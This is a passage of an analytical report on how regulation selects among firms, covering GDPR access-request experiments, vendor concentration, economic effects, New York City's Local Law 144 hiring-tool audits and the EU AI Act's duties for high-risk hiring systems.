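Facebook is an extreme case, but researchers have also tested many ordinary companies by sending them access requests. Between 2015 and 2019, Jacob Kröger, Jens Lindemann and Dominik Herrmann sent three rounds of requests to the vendors of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany. Depending on the round, 19 to 26% of the vendors did not reply or could not be reached, 15 to 53% fulfilled the request, and 7 to 13% of responses contained deceptive or misleading statements. The share of fulfilled requests fell between the start of the GDPR and the end of the study, which is consistent with companies preparing for the deadline and then losing interest.

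In 2019, James Pavur and Casey Knerr tested whether organizations check who is requesting personal data. With Knerr's consent, Pavur requested Knerr's data from about 150 organizations, 83 of which held some. About 24% of the 83 handed over data without properly checking who was asking, and 13% ignored the request. Another 5% replied that they had nothing, although Knerr had an account with them, and 3% misunderstood and said they had deleted the data. In a similar experiment that year, Mariano Di Martino and colleagues obtained other people's data from 15 of 55 organizations.

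These failures have different causes. A firm that never answers may know exactly what data it holds but lack the staff to handle the request. A firm that releases a person's data to an impostor did find the right data. The clearest sign of poor understanding is a false reply that the firm holds nothing, which only about four organizations gave in Pavur and Knerr's test. But neither experiment could detect every incomplete answer, because the researchers did not know everything the companies held.

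Pavur told the BBC that very large companies, especially in technology, tended to do well. Small ones tended to ignore the request, and the worst were mid-sized firms that knew about the GDPR but had no real procedure for handling requests. This is an impression from one experiment, but it is consistent with a rule that rewards the capacity to respond. It is harder to reconcile with the Facebook hearing, since a company can run a smooth download service and still not know what the file leaves out. The experiments date from the GDPR's early years, and many firms have probably automated their replies since.

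### Privacy officers and the engineers they advise

For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed leading privacy officers in the United States, Germany, Britain, France and Spain to learn whether privacy staff can change what a company does. In the United States and Germany, they found officers with real power, who had access to top management, placed staff in business units and helped design products. In France and Spain, privacy work more often meant satisfying the data protection authority's formal requirements.

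Their explanation for the American result conflicts with Edelman's theory that vague laws encourage symbolic compliance. The FTC enforced a broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices, which companies could not satisfy by completing a form. Because companies were unsure what would prompt a case, they hired people who could anticipate customers' objections. On this account, vagueness made privacy officers more important, provided that the regulator was active.

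Ari Ezra Waldman reached a much bleaker conclusion in *Industry Unbound* (2021), which draws on internal documents and interviews with scores of technology workers. Waldman found that privacy officers' ambitions seldom reached the engineers and designers who built the products. Impact assessments became checklists, and many employees thought of privacy as little more than security or a notice to users. Waldman applies Edelman's theory and argues that companies use these procedures to look compliant while they keep collecting data.

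The researchers disagree partly because they spoke to different people. Bamberger and Mulligan deliberately chose privacy officers with strong reputations, who had good reason to think their work mattered. Waldman relied more on people lower in the organization, who may not know about bad ideas that a privacy officer stopped before they reached them. Bamberger and Mulligan also did their interviews before the GDPR, which has since given much of Europe a system of data protection officers similar to Germany's, along with more paperwork.

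Facebook's case partly supports both accounts. In 2021, it had senior privacy officers, an outside assessor and a review process, but its engineers still could not trace the data, much as Waldman would expect. However, the warning came from privacy engineers inside the advertising business, where Bamberger and Mulligan think privacy staff are most useful, and the company later spent heavily on what those engineers had asked for. A researcher could compare the two accounts by asking the privacy officer and an engineer at each of several companies, separately, where the same piece of data goes. If the officer's answer matches the record and the engineer's matches the code, the gap between the two answers would measure how far the company's compliance is symbolic.

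## Which firms gained and lost under the GDPR

The GDPR also changed which companies won business, and economists have measured this better than anyone has measured what companies know about their data. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reviews the economists' work and concludes that most of it documents harm to firms. Some studies also found gains in privacy. Few researchers have asked whether the firms that lost business understood their data less well than the firms that gained it.

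### Three ways a data law can favor large firms

Johnson and Shriver, in *Data minimization & concentration*, describe three ways the GDPR could have helped large firms. One is the fixed cost of compliance, which large firms can spread over more sales, much as large German banks spread the cost of their credit models over more loans. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2020), in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, cite an industry estimate of $7.8 billion in compliance costs for the Fortune 500, or nearly $16 million per company. Fixed costs slightly favor firms that understand their systems, because a firm that already knows where its data are has less to find out. But a large firm that doesn't know can pay people to find out, or pay lawyers to help it manage without that knowledge.

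The need for consent also favors well-known companies, whether or not they know what happens to the data they collect. People may agree more readily when they recognize the company asking, and a company with many services can ask once for all of them.

The last way the GDPR could reward understanding is through business customers. A website owner can share legal responsibility with an outside company whose software the site embeds. In 2019, for example, the EU's highest court held that the operator of a site with a Facebook "Like" button was jointly responsible with Facebook for some of the resulting data processing. A cautious website owner therefore has a reason to choose vendors that look legally safe. This would reward understanding if owners could tell which vendors handled data well. If they can't, they will probably follow the old saying, quoted in Johnson and Shriver's slides, that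 nobody gets fired for choosing IBM, and rely on reputation.

### Websites and their vendors

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that websites use to sell advertising, count visitors, host content or add sharing buttons. A visitor's browser contacts these vendors' servers when it loads a page, so an outsider can see which ones a site uses. The sample was just over 27,000 sites, after removing duplicates from the 2,000 most popular in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. The researchers' software opened each site as if from France, once just before the GDPR took effect on May 25, 2018, and 13 times between then and early December.

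One week after the deadline, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down 15% from 14.5. About three-quarters of the fall came within days of the deadline, which makes causes other than the law unlikely. The main weakness is that the researchers had only one scan from before the deadline and no unaffected group of websites for comparison. If sites had already dropped vendors in preparation, the 15% would understate the law's effect, although other data suggest that vendor use was fairly flat that spring.

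Websites were also more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. Johnson and colleagues measured the effect on market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all vendors' market shares in percent. It ranges from near zero, when there are many tiny vendors, to 10,000 for a monopoly. They counted a vendor's market share as its percentage of all links between websites and vendors.

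Suppose three vendors have 50, 30 and 20 links. The index is 50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800. Websites then cut 20 links, leaving the vendors with 45, 24 and 11. Their shares are now 56.25%, 30% and 13.75%, and the index has risen 12% to about 4,250. The largest vendor has lost links but gained market share. If each vendor had lost a fifth of its links, the index would have stayed at 3,800.

The real index rose from 146 to 171, or 17%. It is low because the researchers first treated all vendors as one market, from advertising exchanges to suppliers of fonts. The results for the four main types of vendor were as follows:

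| | Vendors per site, after one week | Concentration, after one week | Vendors per site, end of 2018 | Concentration, end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | −15% | +17% | about 0% | +1% |
| Advertising | −24% | +25% | −6% | +6% |
| Hosting | −10% | +2% | +5% | −2% |
| Audience measurement | −11% | +6% | −2% | about 0% |
| Social media | −12% | +4% | −3% | −4% |

Google's services increased their combined share of all links from 28.8% to 31.9%, and Facebook's share rose from 3.4% to 3.6%. Without these two companies, concentration would have fallen by 6%. But both also lost customers; for example, the share of sites using Google Analytics fell from 78% to 72%.

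The 17% rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, though people who quote the figure often leave this out. The published version of the study, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), reports that the rise lasted only among advertising vendors, which regulators had scrutinized most. Even among them, three-quarters of the initial rise had gone by December.

Only a third of the broken links between websites and vendors had returned by the end of the year. Most of the recovery came from websites adopting vendors they had not used before, rather than taking back old ones that had learned to comply. Johnson and colleagues think the number of vendors recovered because websites stopped expecting fines and the industry was growing anyway. Sites whose visitors came mainly from countries with lenient regulators were back to their old number of vendors by July, whereas sites in the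 strictest countries took until the end of the year. The later figures are less reliable than the first week's, because more things besides the GDPR had time to affect them.

### A second study with a longer history

Peukert and colleagues had better evidence of what websites did before the GDPR. They used a public archive to follow 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, with 21 observations before the law and 12 after. After adjusting for existing trends, they found that sites with EU audiences cut the number of outside domains they contacted by 8.1%, and other sites by 2.4%. Both groups made larger cuts, of 12.8% and 5.5%, in domains that set cookies, the files that let a vendor recognize a browser. On the same date a year earlier, the changes had been under 1%.

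The archive's computers were in California, so Peukert and colleagues could have missed changes that websites made only for European visitors, which may partly explain why they found a smaller drop than the other team. They also found that Google's market share rose significantly while every other vendor's share fell or stayed the same. The two teams' methods had different weaknesses, but both found that Google gained relative to its rivals in the months after the GDPR. Peukert's team also projected that total vendor use at EU-oriented sites would take 22 months to recover, much longer than in the other study, and that the drop in cookies might last.

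### Better vendors or only bigger ones

Johnson and colleagues suggest that large vendors may have offered "a better product or better compliance with the regulation". Only better compliance could reflect how well vendors understand their systems, and it doesn't necessarily do so.

A website can drop the more careful of two vendors for purely commercial reasons. Suppose it earns 10,000 euros a month through Google's advertising platform and 200 through a small rival. Using Google adds 500 euros a month in expected legal costs, and using the rival, which handles data more carefully, adds 300. The website keeps Google and drops the rival because the rival's expected legal costs exceed the revenue it brings in.

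The theory behind the first study makes a similar point. In Johnson and colleagues' model, websites choose how much to use each vendor, and the expected fine is

0.04 × *α* × *R*,

where *R* is the website's revenue and *α* is the chance, as the website sees it, that it will break the law and pay a fine of 4% of revenue. The fine works like a tax that makes every vendor's service less valuable to the website. Vendors with high costs then leave the market and concentration rises. The vendors in this model differ only in their costs, and none is any safer than another. The 17% rise is therefore what we would expect even if websites had learned nothing about how vendors handled data.

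Among websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google. Ease of compliance can't fully explain this, because Google had not joined the advertising industry's shared system for passing on users' consent choices, so these sites had to send it a separate signal. Google did, however, offer contracts that covered several advertising vendors at once, which may have reassured websites' lawyers. In similar choices between Facebook and another social media vendor, 87% of sites kept Facebook. Three years later, Facebook's own engineers wrote that they could not adequately control how its systems used data.

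Websites did not always keep the largest vendor of each type. Taboola, the largest vendor of ads designed to look like articles, survived only 22% of its contests, though it had just 23. Hotjar, the leader in tools for testing a site's design, survived half. But the advantage of Google and Facebook in the largest markets outweighed these exceptions.

Peukert and colleagues came closest to a direct test, using the privacy policies of 3,993 vendors from before and after the GDPR. They found no clear shift away from vendors that disclosed collecting or sharing personal data, as would be expected if websites were choosing vendors on privacy. Vendors did become more likely to disclose what they collected, which may mean that some had looked into it for the first time. But a lawyer can write such a policy without tracing any data. Websites with EU audiences also moved slightly toward vendors with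 European web addresses. Such an address is easy to check and may reduce legal risk, but it doesn't show how well a vendor knows its systems.

Fear of fines seems to explain websites' decisions better. A fine can reach 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of 1 billion euros could be fined up to 40 million. That is most of its yearly European revenue if it earns 5% of its revenue in the EU, but only 4% if it earns everything there. Johnson and colleagues found that sites with few European visitors did make the deepest cuts. Three months after the deadline, sites with at most 10% of their visitors in the EU used about six fewer vendors for a European visitor than for an American one. Sites with mostly European visitors limited data sharing the least, using about one fewer.

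Regulators gave websites little help in telling good vendors from bad. They imposed no penalties on websites' vendors in 2018, and 21 of 30 national data protection authorities later reported that they did not have enough staff, money or technical resources. If regulators had published a series of decisions, websites might have learned which practices and vendors to avoid.

Recognition by users does not seem to have been what helped Google and Facebook, since concentration rose about as much at sites that used a known consent platform (18%) as at other sites (17%). Consent notices also gave users little chance to recognize vendors. In a survey of 1,000 popular European sites in August 2018, none named its vendors on the first screen of its notice. Irish and Dutch regulators found that in 2019 many sites were still setting cookies before users had agreed to them. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*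 (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined 680 popular British sites that used the five leading consent platforms. Only 11.8% met three minimal conditions: users had to give consent by a clear action, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no boxes could be ticked in advance. In 2022, the Belgian data protection authority ruled that the advertising industry's consent system itself violated the GDPR.

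These findings suggest that websites mostly kept vendors that were familiar and profitable. They don't show that Google handled data worse than the vendors it beat, some of which may have been careless. A researcher could test whether the GDPR selected for understanding by sending the same access and deletion requests to pairs of similar-sized vendors, one that websites kept and one that they dropped. More accurate answers from the vendors that websites kept would mean that it did select for understanding.

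### Storage, profits and apps

Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare its EU customers with similar American ones. After the GDPR, the EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than if they had followed the American trend. That is about 13% less data for each unit of computing (0.74 / 0.85 ≈ 0.87). The researchers estimate that the law had the same effect as a 20% increase in the cost of data, though the effect varied widely between firms and industries.

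Some of this was the purpose of the law, which requires firms to keep no more personal data than they need. Firms may also have learned about their data, because a firm that wants to delete the right data has to find out what it has. But a firm can also delete everything more than two years old without looking at any of it. The main threat to the estimate is that the records come from one provider, so a firm that moved its files to another provider or to its own servers would appear to have deleted them. European and American firms may also have diverged for reasons unrelated to privacy.

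In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente (2022) compared companies in 61 countries and 34 industries by how exposed they were to the GDPR through sales to the EU. Exposed companies' profits fell by about 8% and their sales by about 2%. Small technology companies' profits fell by almost twice the average, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

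The gap between the two averages suggests that the law raised costs as well as reducing sales. A company with sales of 100 million euros and costs of 90 million makes a profit of 10 million. If its sales are 2% lower and its profit is 8% lower, it has sales of 98 million and a profit of 9.2 million, so its costs are 88.8 million. If costs had fallen in line with sales, they would have been 88.2 million. The extra 600,000 euros could be the cost of compliance, or of running the business with less data.

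This is the most direct evidence that the GDPR was hardest on small firms, at least in technology. Its main weakness is that companies selling to Europe were also exposed to other events there after 2018, such as slower growth and uncertainty over Brexit. These events could explain part of the average loss, though it is less obvious why they would have spared large technology companies. The accounts don't show how well any company knew its data, so we can't tell from them whether small firms lost because they were less competent or because they had fewer sales over which to spread the cost.

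Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) report the largest effects in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They conclude that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how developers decide to enter the market and how people choose apps, they estimate that the law will eventually reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

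The exits are difficult to interpret. An app that its maker abandoned years ago counts as much as a popular one. Many apps also contain ready-made advertising or analytics software from other companies, and their developers may not know what data it collects. Withdrawing an app for that reason is what one would want from a developer who does not understand it. Another developer may have understood a small app well and decided that the few hundred euros it earned each year did not justify the paperwork. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because some of the apps that were never released would probably have been good.

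The study's weak point is that it has no unaffected app store for comparison. Google was changing its own rules in the same period, for instance by requiring new apps from August 2018 to support a recent version of Android, which may have discouraged some developers. According to Johnson's review, studies across the literature have trouble finding a comparison group because the GDPR affected so many firms outside Europe. Firms also differed in how far they complied.

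### Relief for smaller firms

The EU is now reducing one of the fixed costs. Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 the European Parliament adopted Omnibus IV, a simplification package that raises the size limit for exemption from keeping data-processing records from 250 employees to 1,000. Firms must still keep records of high-risk processing. The rest of the package gives similar relief to "small mid-caps", a new category for firms that have outgrown the usual definition of a small or medium-sized business.

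The Commission had proposed limiting this category to firms with up to 750 employees and 150 million euros in annual revenue. According to První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026), Parliament and the member states raised the limits to fewer than 1,000 employees and either up to 200 million euros in revenue or up to 172 million in total assets. The Commission estimated that its proposal would cover almost 38,000 firms. Parliament passed the four laws in the package with 572 to 627 votes in favor. European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) noted on November 27 that the Council, which represents the member states, still had to adopt them formally before they could take effect.

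Many exempt firms will lose little understanding by not keeping the record, because keeping it requires so little. But in a firm with 900 employees and hundreds of databases, the record may be the only list of what the firm does with personal data. The number of employees is also a poor guide to risk, because an advertising vendor with 40 staff can hold data on millions of people. The exception for high-risk processing should cover such a vendor, but a firm can't know whether the exception applies until it has examined what it does with its data, which is much of the work of writing a record.

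The relief also addresses only the cost of compliance. Websites will still share responsibility for what their vendors do, so they have a reason to prefer well-known vendors. A small vendor that stops keeping records may even find it harder to reassure a cautious customer.

Broader changes to the GDPR are further off. On October 21, the Council agreed on its position on a separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, which would simplify data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports that the member states want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data, make AI training easier and modernize the rules on third-party cookies (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). They still have to negotiate the final text with Parliament.

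## New York City's audit law for hiring software

Websites choosing vendors under the GDPR had no good way to tell which ones handled data carefully. New York City tried to produce comparable public information about hiring software. Local Law 144, passed in 2021, forbids employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for racial and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates that a tool is being used. The law took effect in July 2023 and was the first anywhere to require such audits of commercial software.

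Most employers lease these tools from vendors, so they are deployers, like the hospitals that use sepsis models. The law applies only to employers and employment agencies, partly because the city has no power over software companies based elsewhere. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### What the impact ratio measures

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

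impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a tool advances 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

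The ratio doesn't measure how well the tool finds good workers. A program that picked 35% of applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 and be useless. It also doesn't explain why the groups differ. A tool might have a ratio of 0.75 because it marks down people who took time off to raise children, or because the women who applied were less likely than the men to have a license that the job requires. An employer could address the first problem by changing the tool, and perhaps the second by advertising the job more widely. The ratio is the same whether recruiters interview everyone the tool recommends or ignore its recommendations.

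Some tools give scores instead of selecting people. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may be far from the cutoff the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 55 men and 45 women score above the median. The audit would report a ratio of 45/55, or 0.82. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, it will interview about 12 men and 8 women, a ratio of 0.67.

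### Which tools the law covers

The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgment. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this standard if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If a score counts for 40% of a decision and an interview and a written test count for 30% each, the law applies. If the employer changes the weights to 33% for the score, 34% for the interview and 33% for the test, the law probably doesn't apply, although the software is the same.

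Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, and to decide correctly they need to know how their recruiters work. A company's policy may give the score a third of the weight, while a recruiter with 500 applications opens only the 50 with the highest scores. For the other 450 applicants, the score is the only criterion. A lawyer who read only the policy would conclude that the law did not apply, but the company could discover the recruiter's practice from its software's logs.

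### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For the study *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer in the autumn of 2023. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about low-wage jobs. The students could also have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

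These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might use one that the law does not cover. It might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have had an audit done and kept the results private, or posted them where nobody could find them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if the law covered 20 of the 391 employers, but 6% if it covered 300.

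The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right, and the employers that replied may not be typical. One company said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Another employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

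Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), believed that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that line. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. One employer took down a report that had ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though possibly only because it had stopped using the tool.

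Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found a larger set of 116 audits published by early November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. In the Cornell study, 2.3% of ratios were below 0.8. Much of the difference comes from counting audits instead of ratios. A full audit has up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If 2.3% of ratios were below 0.8 and they were scattered at random, about 41% of full audits would contain at least one.

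Missing data make both sets of results less certain. In the collection of 116 audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.9, and rejects another 50 people whose sex is unknown. If all 50 were women, the selection rate for women would be 90/250, or 36%, and the ratio would be 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under extreme assumptions of this kind. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the rest. The city also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which mostly removes Indigenous applicants.

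### Where the auditors got their data

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. The employer had to arrange the audit, but the vendor often held the data, and several auditors had trouble getting it. Some ran into non-disclosure agreements between vendor and employer. One said he or she had to be aggressive with vendors, and that getting them to cooperate was one of the biggest obstacles to compliance.

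The city's rules let an employer rely on an audit that pools data from many of the vendor's customers. According to the National Law Review, the employer must have given the auditor data from its own use of the tool, unless it has never used the tool. The rules set no minimum share of the pooled data that must come from the employer.

When an audit pools data from many employers, the combined result can hide a poor result at an employer with few applicants. Suppose a vendor's other customers have 100,000 applicants, half of them women, and the tool selects 40% of the men and 38% of the women. One employer adds 500 men and 500 women. It has set a stricter cutoff for a different kind of job, and the tool selects 40% of its men but only 20% of its women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.50 for that employer but 0.95 for the pool. The employer can post the pooled ratio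 and may never learn its own. Hospitals that count their parent company's tests as their own face the same problem.

Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that contained many identical figures and probably reported the same analysis. This is legal because the law lets employers use pooled data. A large pool gives a more precise estimate of how the tool behaves on average, but none of the four companies can learn much from it about its own hiring.

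An auditor who has too little real data may use test data, and 16% of the audit reports were based on it. At least one auditor gave invented applicants random scores. With enough applicants, this gives every group a ratio near 1 whatever the tool does. Groves and colleagues heard of a client that had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. Other auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules prohibit.

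Some evidence suggests that employers learned from the audits. One auditor compared clients' reactions to the "stages of grief": they first insisted that they had sent the wrong data, then despaired, and finally accepted the result. Another said that some clients were reluctant to share data but gave full access once the first results suggested a problem. An auditor also said the process gave companies a single document about the system and a shared vocabulary for discussing it. These accounts come from people who sell audits and related advice, and nobody tested the clients before and after. Still, a company that had never compared its selection rates plausibly learned something by doing so.

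Repeating the audit every year seems to have added less. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023, and some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones. Employers without a new report may have stopped using the tool.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the first two years of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department relied mostly on complaints. To test this, the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation. Applicants also have trouble complaining because they usually can't tell whether an employer uses a covered tool.

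The department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The comptroller examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how employers had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Both reviews looked only at employers that had posted something. They left out employers that had declared their tools not covered by the law, so posting an audit made scrutiny more likely.

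The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits, consult technical experts, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts the audits the law requires and produced the ones with the identical figures.

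They describe enforcement actions as rare up to then, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of none in mid-2025. The department has since become more assertive. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026, after the city had replied to the comptroller. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, along with pricing and subscriptions. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, which would at least require them to find out which tools they use.

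### Which employers the law favored

The employers that benefited most from Local Law 144 seem to be those that could classify themselves as not covered. They avoided paying for an audit, being embarrassed by a bad result and drawing the department's attention. Nobody knows how many classified themselves wrongly, so this is more a judgment about incentives than a measured effect.

Good lawyers could advise an employer on how much weight to give a score and judge whether publishing the audit results was worth the risk. One violation every day for a year would cost at most $547,500. If an employer thinks it has a 5% chance of paying that, and that posting a ratio of 0.75 would add a 10% chance of losing a $5 million discrimination suit, the expected cost is about $27,000 for staying silent and $500,000 for posting. DLA Piper advises employers to consider having outside counsel conduct a "privileged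 review" of their audits, which can find faults and keep the findings confidential. Such a review could improve an employer's understanding, but applicants would not learn what it found.

The cost of compliance does not explain why so few employers posted audits. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, companies that can easily afford one. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), written by two staff members of the audit firm Eticas, also describes software that automates much of the work. Neither of the studies that collected audits compared small employers with large ones, so there is no good evidence that the law favored either.

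Employers that understood their tools gained little. Those that knew their tools were biased had a reason not to disclose it, and an employer that knew its tool was fair and predicted performance well could publish only the fairness results. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts this result when a law exposes the faults firms find but does not effectively make them look for faults. Wright and colleagues are more hopeful, and think the law's best chance of changing the industry is to make employers measure results and discuss whether they need the tools at all. The company that stopped using its tools in New York may be an example, though the law does not require anyone to check whether its human recruiters are more biased than the software.

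Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Their proposal is closer to the EU AI Act, which classifies hiring systems largely by purpose. It would remove the incentive to adjust weights on paper, but employers could still post a pooled ratio from which they learned little about their own hiring. The demonstrations the city has promised could address that. An inspector could ask an employer to predict its impact ratio at the cutoff its recruiters use, and then calculate the ratio from its last 1,000 applications.

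## The EU AI Act

Unlike New York's audit law, the EU AI Act covers hiring software because of its purpose. The Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, along with systems used for purposes such as credit scoring and school admissions. It places most duties on the provider, who usually knows more about the software than the employer does.

The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems have not started. The EU set them for August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028. Nobody can yet measure which firms the Act favors, but its text shows which duties require an organization to understand its system, and researchers have studied documents similar to those it requires.

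### From résumé to shortlist

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026), written with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, describes how a typical tool for ranking job applicants works. The tool first extracts information, such as past jobs and skills, from each résumé and from the job description. It then turns both into vectors (lists of numbers) and scores each applicant by how similar the two vectors are. Recruiters get a shortlist of the highest scorers and make the final decision.

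A common measure is cosine similarity. For vectors *a* and *b*, it is

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|),

where the top multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths. Suppose the job description becomes (3, 4) and two applicants become (4, 3) and (5, 0). All three vectors have length 5, so the first applicant scores 24/25, or 0.96, and the second scores 15/25, or 0.60. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, and a single entry usually has no meaning that anyone can name. An engineer can repeat the arithmetic exactly without learning which part of someone's career raised the score. Older tools that counted weighted keywords were easier to check, as Punzi and colleagues note, but they often missed the meaning of the text.

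The Act exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, but never systems that profile people. A provider whose system ranks people therefore probably can't avoid the Act's duties by describing the ranking as advice.

### The provider's duties

| Duty | What the provider of the ranking tool must do | Could a firm do this without understanding the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the tool against thresholds chosen beforehand | It could copy a list of risks, but it could not choose sensible thresholds or explain a failed test |
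| Data governance (Article 10) | Examine its data for gaps and biases | Only superficially |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Write the file and keep it current | Largely |
| Logging (Article 12) | Make the tool record events automatically | Yes |
| Instructions (Article 13) | Tell employers how accurate the tool is and when it may fail | Only in vague terms |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Design the tool so that people can interpret, override and stop it | It could add a stop button, but it could not tell recruiters which scores to distrust |
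| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Reach a suitable level of accuracy and declare it | Not if someone checks the figure |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Keep written procedures for design, testing, data and incidents | Yes |

Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain. Some items are easy, such as the system's name, version and purpose, but others are hard to write honestly without knowing the system well. The provider must give the reasons for its main design choices, state what the system optimizes and what trade-offs the provider made, and report the system's accuracy for specific groups. The documentation must also include dated test reports signed by the people responsible.

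A firm can still produce convincing text under every heading of the technical documentation. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) gave a language model an extract from the Act and a short description of an AI system, then asked it to write part of the documentation with realistic, consistent details. The purpose was to test whether other language models can assess compliance, but the method would work just as well for a provider whose staff had never tested the product.

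For most high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, including hiring tools, no outsider has to review the technical documentation before sale. The provider checks its own quality management system, examines the documentation and confirms that it developed the system as described. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. Biometric systems are the only ones on the list that can require a notified body, the kind of private assessor that PIP deceived.

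This keeps costs down for small firms, but it also means the conformity assessment selects for almost nothing, because a provider can sign the declaration whether or not it understands its tool. Any selection has to come from authorities that inspect tools already on the market, or from providers' fear of such an inspection. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide revenue.

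### The employer's duties

An employer that buys the tool is its deployer. It must follow the instructions, monitor the tool, report serious incidents and keep the logs for at least six months. It must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must tell applicants that it uses the tool, and have people with suitable competence, training and authority oversee it. Among employers, only public ones and private firms that provide public services must also assess the effects on fundamental rights.

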